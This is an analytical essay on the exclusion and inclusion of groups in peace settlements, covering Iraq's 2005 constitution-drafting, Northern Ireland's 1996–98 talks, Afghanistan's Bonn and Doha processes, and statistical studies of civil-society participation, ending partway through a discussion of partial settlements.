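Only 17 Sunni Arabs entered the 275-member National Assembly. The main Shia alliance won 140 seats and the Kurdish list 75. If Sunni Arabs had won seats in proportion to their share of the population, they would have had between 41 and 55.

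Political leaders chose the boycott and are responsible for its effects, but it explains only part of the shortfall in Sunni Arab representation. Some Sunni Arabs stayed at home because they feared the insurgents, so their absence was neither their own choice nor the convenor's. The occupation authority had also enacted an electoral system that treated the whole country as a single constituency, so low turnout in a province reduced its representation. With a fixed number of seats for each province, even a handful of voters in Anbar would have elected all of Anbar's members. Iraq adopted provincial constituencies for the next election, in December 2005.

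The boycott left Sunni Arabs without a place in the negotiations at the beginning. More seats would not have let them block a draft, since the Shia alliance alone had a majority. Several boycotting leaders had said before the vote that they would still discuss the constitution afterwards, and leading Shia and Kurdish politicians had promised to include them.

### Fifteen late members

The winners of the election took three months to form a government. On 10 May the assembly appointed a 55-member drafting committee, which according to Morrow had no Sunni Arab representation. Its chairman was Humam Hamoudi of the Supreme Council for the Islamic Revolution in Iraq (SCIRI), a powerful Shia party with ties to Iran.

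Sistani and the American government both wanted Sunni Arabs brought in, and Hamoudi agreed. One proposal was to choose them through several weeks of regional meetings, but Shia and Kurdish members thought this would take too long. Sunni Arab politicians nominated fifteen people instead. Critics complained that the nominees came mostly from the Baghdad elite, and the defence minister, himself a Sunni Arab, said they represented the Baath Party's ideology. The International Crisis Group thought that the fifteen were fairly representative of their community, and that this was why the talks stalled.

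The fifteen Sunni Arabs and one member from the small Sabean religious minority brought the committee to 71 members. Sunni Arabs held 21 per cent of the places, slightly more than their estimated share of the population. Accounts conflict on whether the fifteen could vote. The International Crisis Group calls them full voting members, while Morrow writes that they had no vote because voters had not elected them, and that the committee adopted decision by consensus to reassure them. A vote would not have helped them much, because the other 56 members could outvote them. Consensus would have helped them more if the committee had continued to make the decisions.

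Morrow dates the Sunni Arab members' first meeting to 8 July and the International Crisis Group to 13 July. On 19 July gunmen in Baghdad killed one of these members, Mijbil Sheikh Issa, and an aide. Half an hour earlier, Issa had told the International Crisis Group that the Shia and Kurds had settled federalism among themselves and had expected the newcomers simply to sign. The killers were probably Sunni Arab insurgents who objected to his taking part. Other Sunni Arab members suspended their participation and returned on 25 July, after the government had promised them better protection. Some later summaries mention several murdered drafters, but neither Morrow nor the International Crisis Group names another committee member who was killed.

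### The deadline and the "kitchen"

By the end of July Hamoudi wanted more time, as did senior Kurdish negotiators, many Shia members and most of the important civil society organisations. The American ambassador, Zalmay Khalilzad, called in the party leaders and insisted on the 15 August deadline. Morrow considers American pressure the main reason the assembly let the 1 August deadline for an extension pass. The International Crisis Group adds that some Iraqi leaders also wanted to keep to the timetable. It suspects Washington was preparing to withdraw troops in 2006 and needed signs of progress.

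On 8 August the negotiations moved from the committee to private meetings of party leaders, which committee members nicknamed "the kitchen". The regular participants were Abdul Aziz al-Hakim of SCIRI, the Shia prime minister Ibrahim al-Jaafari, and the two main Kurdish leaders, Jalal Talabani and Masoud Barzani. Khalilzad attended regularly, and his embassy circulated its own English-language revision of the draft. The Sunni Arab members had no right to attend and were rarely invited until the others had agreed on the essentials.

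The fifteen therefore had about a month, including the days lost after the murder, to work out and defend a position. The Kurds arrived with draft texts, agreed limits and experienced foreign advisers, while the Sunni Arabs had no common position until August.

Despite the haste, the draft was late. The assembly extended the deadline by a week, the speaker announced another three days, and the talks then continued with doubtful legal authority. On 25 August President George W. Bush telephoned Hakim to ask for concessions to the Sunni Arabs. Three days later the Sunni Arab members withdrew, and the assembly accepted the draft without a vote.

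Morrow thinks a longer process would have helped win over the Sunni Arabs. Influential Sunni Arabs were beginning to accept some forms of federalism in June and July, and denounced the regional model only after the committee had lost its role. But he also gives reasons to doubt that more time would have helped. The committee kept no minutes, its discussions were abstract, and its members often had no clear instructions from their parties. Some Shia and Kurdish negotiators suspected the Sunni Arabs of wanting to miss the deadline and force a new election. That would have been a sensible strategy for a group that regretted its boycott, but the suspicion alone doesn't show that they were pursuing it.

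### Who was in the room and what they wrote

Federal regions caused the deepest dispute. By late summer the Sunni Arabs were willing to accept a Kurdish region within its existing borders, but they objected to letting other provinces combine. A Shia region in the south and a Kurdish one in the north could leave them in between with little oil. The interim law had allowed no more than three provinces outside Kurdistan to form a region. The leaders' draft removed that limit, and SCIRI hoped to unite as many as nine southern provinces. Many Shia also disliked the idea, including the cleric Moqtada al-Sadr, whose large following was concentrated in Baghdad. The leaders' meetings included Hakim but not Sadr, so they also excluded a large part of Shia opinion.

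The Kurds first asked for regions to keep 65 per cent of the oil revenue from their fields. The final text let the federal government manage "current fields" together with the producing regions and provinces, and required it to share the revenue fairly according to population. It did not mention future fields, which the Kurds took to mean that regions would control them. The International Crisis Group reports that Sistani wanted future revenue shared, while the Kurds refused to let the word "future" appear. The American ambassador attended the meetings, but the embassy did not get the fully centralised oil industry it favoured.

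The draft also banned the "Saddamist Baath" and kept the de-Baathification commission. The Shia and Kurdish parties had suffered under the old regime. Sunni Arabs feared that their rivals would use the provisions against them regardless of what they had personally done, and wanted the law to judge former party members by their conduct. In September the drafters softened the wording on the party, but not enough to satisfy most Sunni Arab groups.

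It is hard to know whether Sunni Arabs would have won more on these points if they had been in the leaders' meetings, since Hakim and the Kurds had strong opposing interests. A smaller clause gives better evidence that moving the talks from the committee to the leaders changed the text. The committee's draft had listed Iraq's minorities by name. After 8 August the leaders, without consulting the minorities' council, replaced the list with one that left out the Armenians and the Shabak, a small northern community. The committee had included nine women and several minority representatives, but the leaders' meetings included no women and no minorities apart from the Kurds.

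The public had even less influence. People had sent about 150,000 written submissions by 15 August, but only about 10,000 came from Sunni Arab areas, all of them from Fallujah. The staff who analysed the submissions could not send the committee a report before 13 August, five days after the committee had stopped work.

### A promised review and the October vote

In early October the assembly tried to make the veto harder to use by requiring two-thirds of registered voters, rather than two-thirds of those who voted, to reject the text in each of three provinces. The UN objected, and the assembly reversed the decision within days.

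Shortly before the vote, the Iraqi Islamic Party agreed to support the constitution in exchange for a new Article 142, which required the next parliament to form a committee representing "the principal components of the Iraqi society". The committee would have four months to propose amendments. Voters would then decide on them in another referendum, subject to the same three-province veto. The article gave Sunni Arabs a chance to renegotiate the constitution, but the veto let the Kurds block any change they disliked. Other Sunni Arab organisations continued to oppose the text.

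Iraqis voted in the constitutional referendum on 15 October 2005. *Republic of Iraq Constitutional Referendum of 14 October 2005* (Kireev 2006) reproduces the electoral commission's results, though its title gives the wrong date.

| Province | Share voting no |
|---|---|
| Anbar | 97.0% |
| Salahaddin | 81.7% |
| Ninewa | 55.1% |
| Diyala | 48.7% |
| Kirkuk | 37.1% |
| Baghdad | 22.3% |
| Nine southern provinces | 1.3% to 5.4% |
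| Three Kurdish provinces | 0.6% to 1.0% |

Nationally, 78.6 per cent voted yes. Two provinces passed the two-thirds threshold for rejection, and a third would have defeated the constitution. In Ninewa, 395,889 of 718,758 valid votes were against it, short of the 479,172 needed. The constitution would have failed if about 83,000 yes voters there had voted no, or if about 250,000 more people had turned out to vote no.

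Saleh al-Mutlaq, a leading Sunni Arab negotiator, alleged that soldiers had changed votes in Ninewa. The electoral commission audited unusually high yes votes, and the head of the UN's electoral division called the results "accurate", according to JURIST's *UN certifies Iraqi constitution referendum results* (2005). The Islamic Party's change of side may have decided the result in Ninewa, but the provincial totals cannot show how its supporters voted.

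The veto gave the drafters a weak reason to consider Sunni Arab opinion, because they needed only enough yes votes in one mixed province, not the consent of Sunni Arabs as a community.

### Did Sunni absence cause the violence?

Within months Iraq was in a sectarian civil war. The International Crisis Group had warned in September 2005 that the constitution was likely to fuel the insurgency. In April 2006, the group's Middle East director wrote in *Elections and Constitution Writing in Iraq 2005* (Hiltermann, 2006) that historians might see 2005 as the turning point towards civil war. These are informed judgements, but they come from the same organisation and do not compare the constitution's effect with that of other factors.

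The insurgency began before the drafting committee existed. In July 2003, people close to an armed group threatened anyone who joined the Governing Council, according to a newspaper report relayed by Ridolfo of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. A truck bomb destroyed the UN headquarters in Baghdad that August. Violence also helped cause the absence that supposedly led to it, since insurgents frightened voters away in January 2005 and probably killed Issa that July.

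Earlier exclusions are more plausible causes. The ban on senior Baathists and the dissolution of the army came in May 2003, just before the insurgency grew, and left many trained men aggrieved and without a salary. Other causes at the time included the occupation itself, Shia militias inside the police, and jihadists who wanted a sectarian war. The jihadists' leader in Iraq, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, had been organising attacks on Shia since well before the constitution. In February 2006 bombers destroyed the dome of a major Shia shrine in Samarra, and the killing increased sharply.

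Sunni Arabs voted in large numbers in December 2005 and their main lists won about 55 seats, but the violence got worse. It fell from 2007, after many Sunni tribes had allied with the Americans against the jihadists and Washington had sent more troops, although the constitution had not changed. So Sunni exclusion from the drafting did not start the war and was not enough to sustain it. It may still have made the war worse by persuading moderates that they had nothing to gain from politics, but that effect would be very difficult to measure. Morrow's *Deconstituting Mesopotamia* later concluded that the constitution had codified a breakup of the country that was already well advanced.

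### The settlement up to 2026

Iraq has never amended the constitution, which has been in force for about twenty years. Parliament set up the promised review committee, and its four-month mandate grew to a year. *The Struggle for Iraq's Constitution* (Kfoury) reports that the committee passed that deadline without proposing a single amendment. Later proposals never reached a referendum. In 2019 protesters demanded an end to the division of power by sect, and parliament formed another amendment committee, also without result. *The Iraqi Constitution* (Al-Ali and Auf, 2021) was still proposing solutions for the controversial articles more than fifteen years after the vote.

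Iraq was hardly at peace between 2003 and 2005, and the civil war was at its worst in 2006 and 2007. In 2014 the Islamic State, a successor to Zarqawi's organisation, captured Mosul, the capital of Ninewa, and much of the Sunni Arab north and west. Iraqi forces and their allies took until the end of 2017 to retake the territory. Violence was much lower in the following years.

Iraq has complied poorly with the provisions that the leaders left vague. The constitution required a referendum by the end of 2007 on the status of Kirkuk, which Kurds and Arabs both claim, but it never took place. Twenty years after the constitutional vote, parliament had still not passed a national oil law or created the upper house that the constitution requires. The Kurdish government signed its own oil contracts, and in 2022 the Federal Supreme Court ruled the Kurdish oil law unconstitutional.

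The southern region that Sunni Arabs had feared was never created. In 2011 the council of Salahaddin, a province where more than four-fifths of voters had rejected the constitution, asked for the province to become a region, and the Shia-led government in Baghdad blocked the process. This supports Morrow's view that Sunni Arab opposition to federalism was not fixed, although the change took six years and came in response to an unfriendly prime minister. The authorities barred Mutlaq, who had negotiated for the Sunni Arabs in 2005, from the 2010 election under de-Baathification rules.

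Iraq has continued to hold elections, and defeated prime ministers have left office. But Iraqi parties have kept dividing the top posts by community, with a Shia prime minister, a Kurdish president and a Sunni Arab speaker, though the constitution does not require it. *Iraq's Constitutional Moments and the Institutionalization of Ethno-sectarianism* argues that bargaining between groups set Iraq on an undemocratic course. Bremer's quotas for the Governing Council set the precedent, but the parties that benefit from the arrangement have had their own reasons to keep it.

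## Armed opponents in Northern Ireland and Afghanistan

Bremer's order barred Iraqis from public posts because of the rank they had held in the Baath Party, which they could not change. The British and Irish governments, which convened talks on Northern Ireland between 1996 and 1998, let the political allies of armed groups qualify by changing their behaviour. In Afghanistan, the organisers excluded an entire side of the war from the talks, first the Taliban in 2001 and then the Afghan government in 2020.

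### Talks before disarmament

Unionists, who are mostly Protestant, want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who are mostly Catholic, want it to join the Irish Republic. By the mid-1990s the conflict between them had killed more than 3,000 people. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) fought to end British rule, and loyalist paramilitaries fought to keep it. Sinn Féin was close to the IRA, and two small loyalist parties, the Progressive Unionist Party (PUP) and the Ulster Democratic Party (UDP), were close to the main loyalist paramilitaries.

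The IRA declared a ceasefire in August 1994, and the loyalists followed in October. The British government wanted the paramilitaries to give up some weapons before it would hold all-party talks. Republicans replied that nobody had asked for this before the ceasefires.

The two governments referred the problem to a former US senator, George Mitchell, a Canadian general, John de Chastelain, and a former prime minister of Finland, Harri Holkeri. In January 1996 these three, sitting as the International Body on Arms Decommissioning (1996), reported that the paramilitaries would not disarm before talks. Many of the people they had consulted wanted prior disarmament but were convinced it would not happen. They suggested that some disarmament take place during the talks instead, and that every party first commit itself to six principles:

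- to settle political issues only by democratic and peaceful means
- to work for the total disarmament of all paramilitary organisations
- to let an independent commission verify that disarmament
- to renounce force and threats as ways of influencing the negotiations, and oppose their use by others
- to abide by any agreement, and use only peaceful methods to change it
- to urge an end to "punishment" killings and beatings, and act to prevent them

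These became known as the Mitchell Principles. The report also cautiously mentioned that an election might help build confidence. John Major, the British prime minister, took up that idea, which nationalists disliked. On 9 February the IRA ended its ceasefire with a bomb in London that killed two people. Some believe the election plan contributed to this, according to ARK, a Northern Irish research archive, though the IRA had also been waiting almost eighteen months for talks.

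### An election for seats at the talks

The UK Parliament passed the *Northern Ireland (Entry to Negotiations, etc) Act 1996* in April. Under the Act, voters in each of the 18 constituencies would elect five delegates from party lists, and the ten parties with the most votes overall would each get two more. Each party would choose its negotiators from among its delegates.

These are the results of the election of 30 May, as ARK gives them:

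| Party | Position | Vote | Delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulster Unionist Party (UUP) | Unionist | 24.2% | 30 |
| Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP) | Nationalist | 21.4% | 21 |
| Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) | Unionist | 18.8% | 24 |
| Sinn Féin | Nationalist | 15.5% | 17 |
| Alliance Party | Neither | 6.5% | 7 |
| UK Unionist Party (UKUP) | Unionist | 3.7% | 3 |
| PUP | Unionist (loyalist) | 3.5% | 2 |
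| UDP | Unionist (loyalist) | 2.2% | 2 |
| Women's Coalition | Neither | 1.0% | 2 |
| Labour | Neither | 0.9% | 2 |

The last four parties won no constituency seats and got in through the extra places. Labour qualified with 6,425 votes, while the Green Party came eleventh with 3,647 and got no seats.

The DUP, led by Ian Paisley, objected strongly. According to Conciliation Resources' *Unionists' concerns* (1999), it argued that the system had been "manipulated" to admit parties with paramilitary links. It also complained that small parties had as many places at the negotiating table as large ones. The governments' rules did generally limit every party to three negotiators and three supporters at a meeting. But the convenors had good reason to include the loyalist parties, which an ordinary election would have kept out, because they had influence with men who could restart the violence.

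The same device brought in a group with no weapons. The Women's Coalition, which activists had founded a few weeks before the election, pressed for a Civic Forum and for commitments on victims and integrated education, and the final agreement included them. Others favoured some of these ideas too, so it is hard to say how much the coalition influenced the outcome. The Civic Forum met for only two years.

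The public had little other influence on the drafting. The 110 delegates also formed an assembly that could debate but had no power over the negotiations. The SDLP soon withdrew from it and Sinn Féin never attended. Written submissions from outsiders would "have no status" under the *Rules of Procedure* (1996), which the participants adopted unanimously in July.

### Sufficient consensus, with numbers

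Unlike South Africa's rules, Northern Ireland's set explicit thresholds for sufficient consensus, so a party could work out in advance whether it had a veto. If unanimity failed, a proposal could pass with the support of parties that together

- had won a majority of all valid votes in the 1996 election,
- represented a majority of unionists and a majority of nationalists, and
- made up a majority of the parties taking part.

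Both governments also had to agree, except on Northern Ireland's internal arrangements, where Ireland had no vote. The Irish Times' *McMichael claims "real progress" on talks issue* reported that Gary McMichael of the UDP valued the requirement for a majority of parties because it made small parties more important.

The small loyalist parties mattered even more to the unionist majority. The five unionist parties at the talks had won 393,813 votes between them. The largest, the UUP, had 46 per cent of those, so it couldn't supply a unionist majority alone. With the UDP it had 50.4 per cent, and with the PUP instead it had 52.8. The *Draft Summary Record of Opening Plenary Session* (1997) records that the UKUP pointed out in a debate on 8 July 1997 that the UUP needed one of the two loyalist parties. So the extra places that the DUP disliked also made an agreement possible without the DUP.

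On the nationalist side, the SDLP had 58 per cent of the combined SDLP and Sinn Féin vote. Under the rules, Sinn Féin could not block anything by itself. Its importance to the talks came mainly from its connection to the IRA.

Blocking a proposal was easier than passing one. At the same meeting in July 1997, the UUP, DUP and UKUP all supported a DUP amendment on how to vote on disarmament. The amendment failed because no nationalist party supported it, although the three parties had won 89 per cent of the unionist vote. Two weeks later they voted down the two governments' proposals on disarmament. The Independent noted that this left no basis for claiming unionist consent. The governments still announced that full negotiations would open in September.

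They could do so because the parties did not control admission. Under the Act, the British minister for Northern Ireland judged whether a party met the conditions for taking part, and had to exclude it for as long as it did not.

### Sinn Féin's entry and the DUP's departure

The talks had opened in June 1996 with nine parties. Sinn Féin had won 17 delegates but could not join because the two governments' *Ground Rules for Substantive All-Party Negotiations* (1996) required an "unequivocal restoration" of the IRA ceasefire and a commitment to peaceful methods.

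After Labour won the British election of May 1997, the new prime minister, Tony Blair, offered Sinn Féin a place in the talks by September if the IRA restored its ceasefire. He did not require the IRA to hand over weapons first. The IRA resumed its ceasefire in July, and Sinn Féin affirmed the Mitchell Principles on 9 September.

The DUP and the UKUP, which had both promised their voters not to negotiate with Sinn Féin, walked out in July. Together they had won about 169,000 votes in 1996, compared with Sinn Féin's 116,000, so the talks represented fewer voters after Sinn Féin joined than before. Including Sinn Féin and losing these two parties made more sense as a way to stop the violence than as a way to represent as many people as possible, since the IRA could resume its campaign and the DUP had no comparable force. The rules also let the remaining parties continue if a delegation left,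 so the DUP could not stop the process by walking out.

The governments still needed the UUP. Its leader, David Trimble, stayed and entered the building in September alongside the two loyalist parties, which gave him the majority he needed. A poll had found that 86 per cent of Protestants wanted their representatives there, according to The Independent's *IRA puts a bomb under peace talks*. Later that month the parties finally agreed on how to proceed. The motion passed even though Sinn Féin voted against part of it, according to The Irish Times' *Parties agree finally to talks process after 16 months of wrangling*.

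### Conduct and aims

The ground rules let participants keep pursuing their preferred outcomes, provided they did so peacefully. Sinn Féin could take part while still wanting a united Ireland, and unionists could take part while wanting to prevent one. If the rules had tested participants' aims instead of their conduct, Sinn Féin would have had to accept that Northern Ireland was legitimately British, which would have settled one of the main questions before the talks started.

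The difference was less clear to some republicans. The fifth principle required the parties to abide by any settlement, though it allowed them to seek changes peacefully. Everyone expected a settlement to keep Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom for the time being. The Irish Times' *Statement revives all the old pre-ceasefire doubts* reported the argument that the IRA would therefore be giving up its goal of Irish unity by accepting the principles. That goes too far, because republicans could still pursue unity peacefully. But the IRA's constitution committed it to armed struggle until Britain withdrew, and nationalists were a minority in Northern Ireland. A ban on force was therefore harder for republicans to accept than for unionists, who already had the constitutional position they wanted.

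If a party's place in talks depends on conduct, there must also be a rule about whose conduct counts. Two days after Sinn Féin affirmed the principles, an IRA spokesperson told a republican newspaper that the IRA "would have problems with sections" of them, but that it was not a participant in the talks. The UUP demanded Sinn Féin's expulsion and blamed the IRA for a bomb in the village of Markethill.

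The governments rejected the complaint in their *Conclusions of the Governments on Representations Made by the UUP*. They required a "clear and unmistakable" breach, and reasoned that someone can have problems with a principle and still intend to keep to it. Another republican group had claimed the Markethill bomb, and the governments had no grounds for blaming the IRA. But they warned that they expected the whole republican movement to honour the principles, so Sinn Féin could lose its place for the IRA's actions.

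They enforced this rule twice in early 1998. On 26 January they found that the UDP had broken the principles, after the armed group it represented admitted to killings. They said the party could return if the group kept a complete ceasefire for some weeks, and it was back before the end of February.

On 20 February 1998, the British and Irish governments excluded Sinn Féin because they had concluded that the IRA was involved in the murders of Brendan Campbell and Robert Dougan. Sinn Féin said it disavowed all killings and that the IRA had declared its ceasefire intact. It complained that Britain had both brought the charge and helped decide it, and that Sinn Féin's voters would lose their representation. In their *Governments' Statement on the Suspension of Sinn Féin from Talks* (1998), the governments noted that the IRA had not explicitly denied involvement. They expected Sinn Féin to be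 able to return on 9 March if the ceasefire held, and the party returned later that month.

The objection about Britain's two roles was fair, and the governments acknowledged that the process was political rather than legal. They also had a practical reason to act, because the UUP would have left if the governments had ignored the murders, according to The Irish Times' *Governments keep door open for Sinn Fein*. Permanent expulsion could have ended the IRA ceasefire. Excluding Sinn Féin for a few weeks punished it to some degree without making either outcome likely.

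### Whether the test worked

The parties reached the Good Friday Agreement on 10 April 1998. It set up a government shared between unionists and nationalists, and institutions linking Northern Ireland with the Irish Republic. Northern Ireland would remain in the United Kingdom unless a majority there voted to leave. Paramilitary prisoners whose organisations kept a ceasefire would go free within two years. In May, 71 per cent of voters in Northern Ireland approved the agreement, although unionists were much more divided than nationalists.

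The test worked well for getting armed groups' allies into the talks while keeping the UUP there. It was less reliable as evidence that the groups had given up violence for good. The IRA had not destroyed any weapons when the agreement was signed, as the DUP had predicted. It began to disarm in October 2001 and finished in September 2005, more than five years after the target date. Perhaps the test could only show that a group was holding its fire while it had something to gain from the talks. That was still useful, because the talks gave the group's leaders time to persuade their members.

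The peace has largely held, although a splinter group killed 29 people in Omagh in August 1998. The power-sharing government has been less durable. It was suspended from October 2002 to May 2007, and boycotts by one main party or another kept it from functioning in 2017–2020 and 2022–2024.

The DUP could not block the agreement in 1998, but it overtook the UUP in the 2003 election, and after that no power-sharing government could be formed without it. It agreed to share power with Sinn Féin in 2007, after further negotiations at St Andrews changed some of the rules and Sinn Féin accepted the police. In effect the governments let the DUP stay outside until it was strong enough to wreck the deal, and then dealt with its demands.

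It's easy to give the admission rules too much credit for all this. *The Good Friday Agreement*, a 2019 history, warns that vivid first-hand accounts encourage people to exaggerate the influence of individuals, and lists politicians, Women's Coalition members and an intelligence officer among those who have been called indispensable. The same caution applies to procedures. By the 1990s the British army and the IRA each doubted that it could win, and the British and Irish governments were working together. Without those conditions, the six principles might have achieved nothing.

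### Bonn, 2001

The United Nations convened talks on Afghanistan's future near Bonn, Germany, on 27 November 2001. The United States had been bombing Afghanistan for seven weeks because the Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of the country, had sheltered al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks of 11 September. Lakhdar Brahimi, who later negotiated with Sistani in Iraq, chaired the talks for the UN.

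Four Afghan delegations took part. The strongest was the Northern Alliance, a coalition of armed groups that had captured Kabul two weeks earlier. Another represented supporters of the former king, Zahir Shah, and two smaller ones represented other exiles. The Taliban had no delegation, although they still held the southern city of Kandahar. The United States was trying to destroy the Taliban government and would not negotiate with it. The Northern Alliance had fought the Taliban for years, and al-Qaeda had murdered the alliance's best-known commander in September.

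The delegations signed an agreement on 5 December under which Hamid Karzai, a Pashtun leader from the south, would head an interim administration for six months. A *loya jirga*, or grand assembly, would then choose a transitional government, and another would adopt a constitution before elections. The Northern Alliance took the ministries of defence, the interior and foreign affairs in the interim administration. Afghans adopted the constitution in January 2004, with a strong presidency and a centralised state, and elected Karzai president that October. By 2006 the Taliban were fighting a major insurgency.

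### Was Bonn the founding mistake?

Brahimi later called the Taliban's absence from Bonn the "original sin" of the settlement. The argument is that they still had support, especially among rural Pashtuns, and that the agreement handed the state to their enemies. Some new officials used their positions to pursue old rivals, whom they accused of being Taliban. Men who might have accepted a modest place in the new order had little choice except exile or war. Including some of them would also have required few concessions, since the Taliban were losing.

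The other parties acted as if there were almost no chance that the Taliban would wreck the deal. The chance turned out to be high, and by the time this was obvious, the Taliban were demanding more to settle.

One reply is that the Taliban would not have come. Their leader, Mullah Omar, had accepted war rather than hand over Osama bin Laden, and nobody knows whether he would have allowed a delegation to go to Bonn. Brahimi claimed only that some of them might have accepted an invitation. The evidence that some commanders would have settled locally is stronger. On 6 December Karzai announced that the Taliban in Kandahar had agreed to surrender in return for an amnesty, though accounts differ on exactly what they had offered. Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, rejected any deal that would leave Omar free, and the Taliban abandoned the city the next day.

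Another reply is that the Taliban might not have kept an agreement. They had protected al-Qaeda, massacred civilians and shut women out of schools and jobs. Taliban delegates who signed in Bonn might not have been able to control fighters in Kandahar, or might have used the time to regroup. Their presence could also have driven the Northern Alliance away. The British and Irish governments could continue the talks without the DUP in 1997 because the UUP and the loyalists were enough for a unionist majority, but nobody could have replaced the Northern Alliance in Kabul in 2001.

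These replies are fairly strong against the idea that a Taliban delegation should have been at Bonn, but weaker against the view that the mistake came in the following months. The new government and the Americans could have offered an amnesty to Taliban who stopped fighting, without giving the movement a seat. Instead, American forces imprisoned some who came forward, including the former foreign minister, Wakil Ahmad Muttawakil, who gave himself up in early 2002.

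Even that more modest claim can't explain the collapse of 2021 by itself, because too much else happened in the preceding twenty years. Pakistan sheltered the Taliban's leaders. Corrupt officials and American raids turned people against the government, and the war in Iraq took troops and attention away from Afghanistan. An amnesty in 2002 might have made the insurgency smaller, but Pakistan would still have had reasons to support it.

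### Doha, 2020

For years the United States said that the Taliban had to renounce violence, break with al-Qaeda and accept the Afghan constitution before talks could begin. Accepting the constitution would have meant giving up the aim they were fighting for, which was to replace it with their own form of Islamic rule. In 2011 Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, described all three as necessary outcomes of negotiations, so they were no longer preconditions for talks.

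President Donald Trump wanted to withdraw American troops, and formal talks with the Taliban began in Doha, Qatar, in 2018. Zalmay Khalilzad, who had pressed Iraq's drafters to meet their deadline in 2005, led the American side. The Taliban called the Afghan government a puppet and refused to negotiate with it. Only the United States could agree to exclude the government from the talks, and it eventually did.

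The United States and the Taliban signed an agreement on 29 February 2020. The United States promised to withdraw all foreign troops within fourteen months. The Taliban promised to stop al-Qaeda and others from using Afghan soil to threaten the United States and its allies. They also promised to begin talks with other Afghans, which were to include discussion of a permanent ceasefire. The agreement also provided for the release of up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners held by the Afghan government, which had not agreed to free them.

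Nezami and Hanifi (2026), writing for the anti-war group World Beyond War, argue that only the withdrawal was truly carried out. They think the main problem was the order of the talks, because the Taliban secured what they most wanted before having to discuss anything with Kabul. They point out that the agreement protected American forces but left the Taliban free to attack Afghan ones. Nearly everyone who answered their survey felt unrepresented at Doha, but Nezami and Hanifi don't report how many people took part or how they were chosen, so the survey can't show what Afghans in general thought.

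The government held up the prisoner releases for months, and talks between the Afghan sides did not start until September 2020. Habiba Sarabi, one of the government's negotiators, told Nezami and Hanifi that the Taliban came when it suited them, sometimes only after evening prayers, once they had finished their other business. She is recalling a negotiation that her side lost, but her account fits the Taliban's incentives. They expected the Americans to leave soon and could hope to win more by waiting than by conceding.

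In April 2021 President Joe Biden announced that American troops would leave by September, regardless of progress in the talks. The Taliban captured their first provincial capital on 6 August and entered Kabul on 15 August, after President Ashraf Ghani fled.

Kabul's exclusion probably contributed to the collapse. It showed soldiers and local leaders that their main ally had made its own arrangements, and it deprived the government of its best bargaining chip, the presence of foreign troops. But including the government in the Doha talks would not have made the Americans stay, and if Washington had insisted on it, the Taliban might have refused to talk at all. The government had other serious weaknesses. Ghani and his rival Abdullah Abdullah each held an inauguration as president in March 2020. The army depended on American air power and on foreign contractors to maintain its aircraft, and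 many units surrendered with little resistance. Nezami and Hanifi themselves list corruption, divided leaders and over-centralised government among the causes of the collapse.

### How far the two cases can be compared

Northern Ireland succeeded after including its armed opponents and Afghanistan failed after excluding them, but the two cases differed in other ways that could also explain the outcomes. The British state was never in danger of collapse, while the Afghan republic relied on foreign money and soldiers throughout its existence. The IRA could not have captured Belfast, whereas by 2020 the Taliban controlled or contested much of the countryside and had a realistic prospect of winning outright. The Irish government opposed the IRA's campaign and helped to run the talks, while Pakistan, the outside power with the most influence over the Taliban, had sheltered them. Sinn Féin had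 also shown in an election how much support it had, which the Taliban never did.

The conditions for joining the talks also differed. Under the Mitchell Principles, Sinn Féin had to renounce force against everyone else at the talks. The Taliban had to stop attacking Americans but could keep killing the Afghans they were supposed to negotiate with next. A rule like Mitchell's would have given the Afghan government more formal protection.

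Enforcing one would have been difficult. Trump called off the talks in September 2019, after a Taliban bomb killed an American soldier, and they resumed about three months later. This resembled the suspensions of 1998, but the British and Irish governments could make Sinn Féin wait because the violence had mostly stopped and Sinn Féin wanted a part in the agreement. By 2020 the United States wanted to leave more than the Taliban wanted a settlement, so threatening to suspend the talks until the Taliban stopped attacking Afghans would have put much less pressure on them.

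## What comparisons of peace processes found

Northern Ireland and Afghanistan differ in too many ways for a comparison of the two to show how much who took part affected the outcome. Statistical studies try to solve this problem by comparing dozens of peace agreements and adjusting for differences between the wars, such as their length and death toll. The best-known studies use the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish database that records which governments and rebel groups fought each other each year, if the fighting caused at least 25 battle deaths that year.

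### Civil society and the risk of renewed war

*Anchoring the Peace* (Nilsson 2012) was the first statistical test of whether peace lasts longer when an agreement involves civil society. It covered 83 agreements that governments and rebels signed between 1989 and 2004, in 40 civil wars. Twenty-eight of the agreements involved civil society in some way. For those, the risk of peace breaking down between the signatories was 64 per cent lower, according to Nilsson's summary for Conciliation Resources. The difference remained after she accounted for economic development and the length and intensity of the war.

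In studies of this kind, "risk" means the hazard, which is the chance that fighting resumes in a given year if it has not resumed already. A hazard ratio is the hazard in one group divided by the hazard in another, with the other measured factors held equal. A ratio of 1 means no difference, 1.5 means the risk is 50 per cent higher, and 0.36 means it is 64 per cent lower. If 10 per cent of the surviving agreements without civil society broke down each year, about 35 per cent would still be holding after ten years. With a hazard ratio of 0.36, the yearly rate for agreements with civil society would be 3.6 per cent, and about 69 per cent would still be holding after ten years.

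Reports differ on the figure from Nilsson's study. Esra Cuhadar's 2020 report for USIP put the reduction at 50 per cent, or 60 per cent where political parties were also involved. The numbers may come from different versions of the statistical model, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size.

Nilsson counted civil society as included if the agreement's text showed that it had helped with the drafting or promised it a role in the peace process afterwards. An agreement that two armies wrote alone could therefore count as inclusive if it promised church leaders places on a monitoring commission. A protest movement that had pushed both armies into signing would not count if the text did not mention it. So the 64 per cent is not an estimate of the effect of taking part in the talks.

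The promise to let churches and unions monitor an agreement could also be a sign that the parties already intended to comply. Parties that expect to break an agreement have little reason to invite outside monitors, while those that intend to comply lose little by doing so. Agreements with such promises might then last longer even if the churches and unions did nothing.

The effect of civil society is also hard to separate from that of political parties in these data, because 22 of the 28 agreements involved both. The other six involved civil society without parties, and include the agreements on Mindanao in the Philippines (1996) and on Bougainville (2001). Nilsson found that peace was more likely to last when both took part, and that civil society made a particularly large difference to overall peace in undemocratic countries. She explains this in terms of legitimacy, and it makes sense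 that churches and unions would matter more to legitimacy where people can't vote their rulers out.

### Settlements that left out some rebels

Nilsson (2008), in *Partial Peace*, doubted that attacks by armed groups left out of a settlement would drive the signatories back to war too. She reasoned that the signatories know who is outside when they sign and will already have allowed for the fighting they expect. Many scholars had argued that such attacks would restart the war, and that a settlement should therefore include every armed group.

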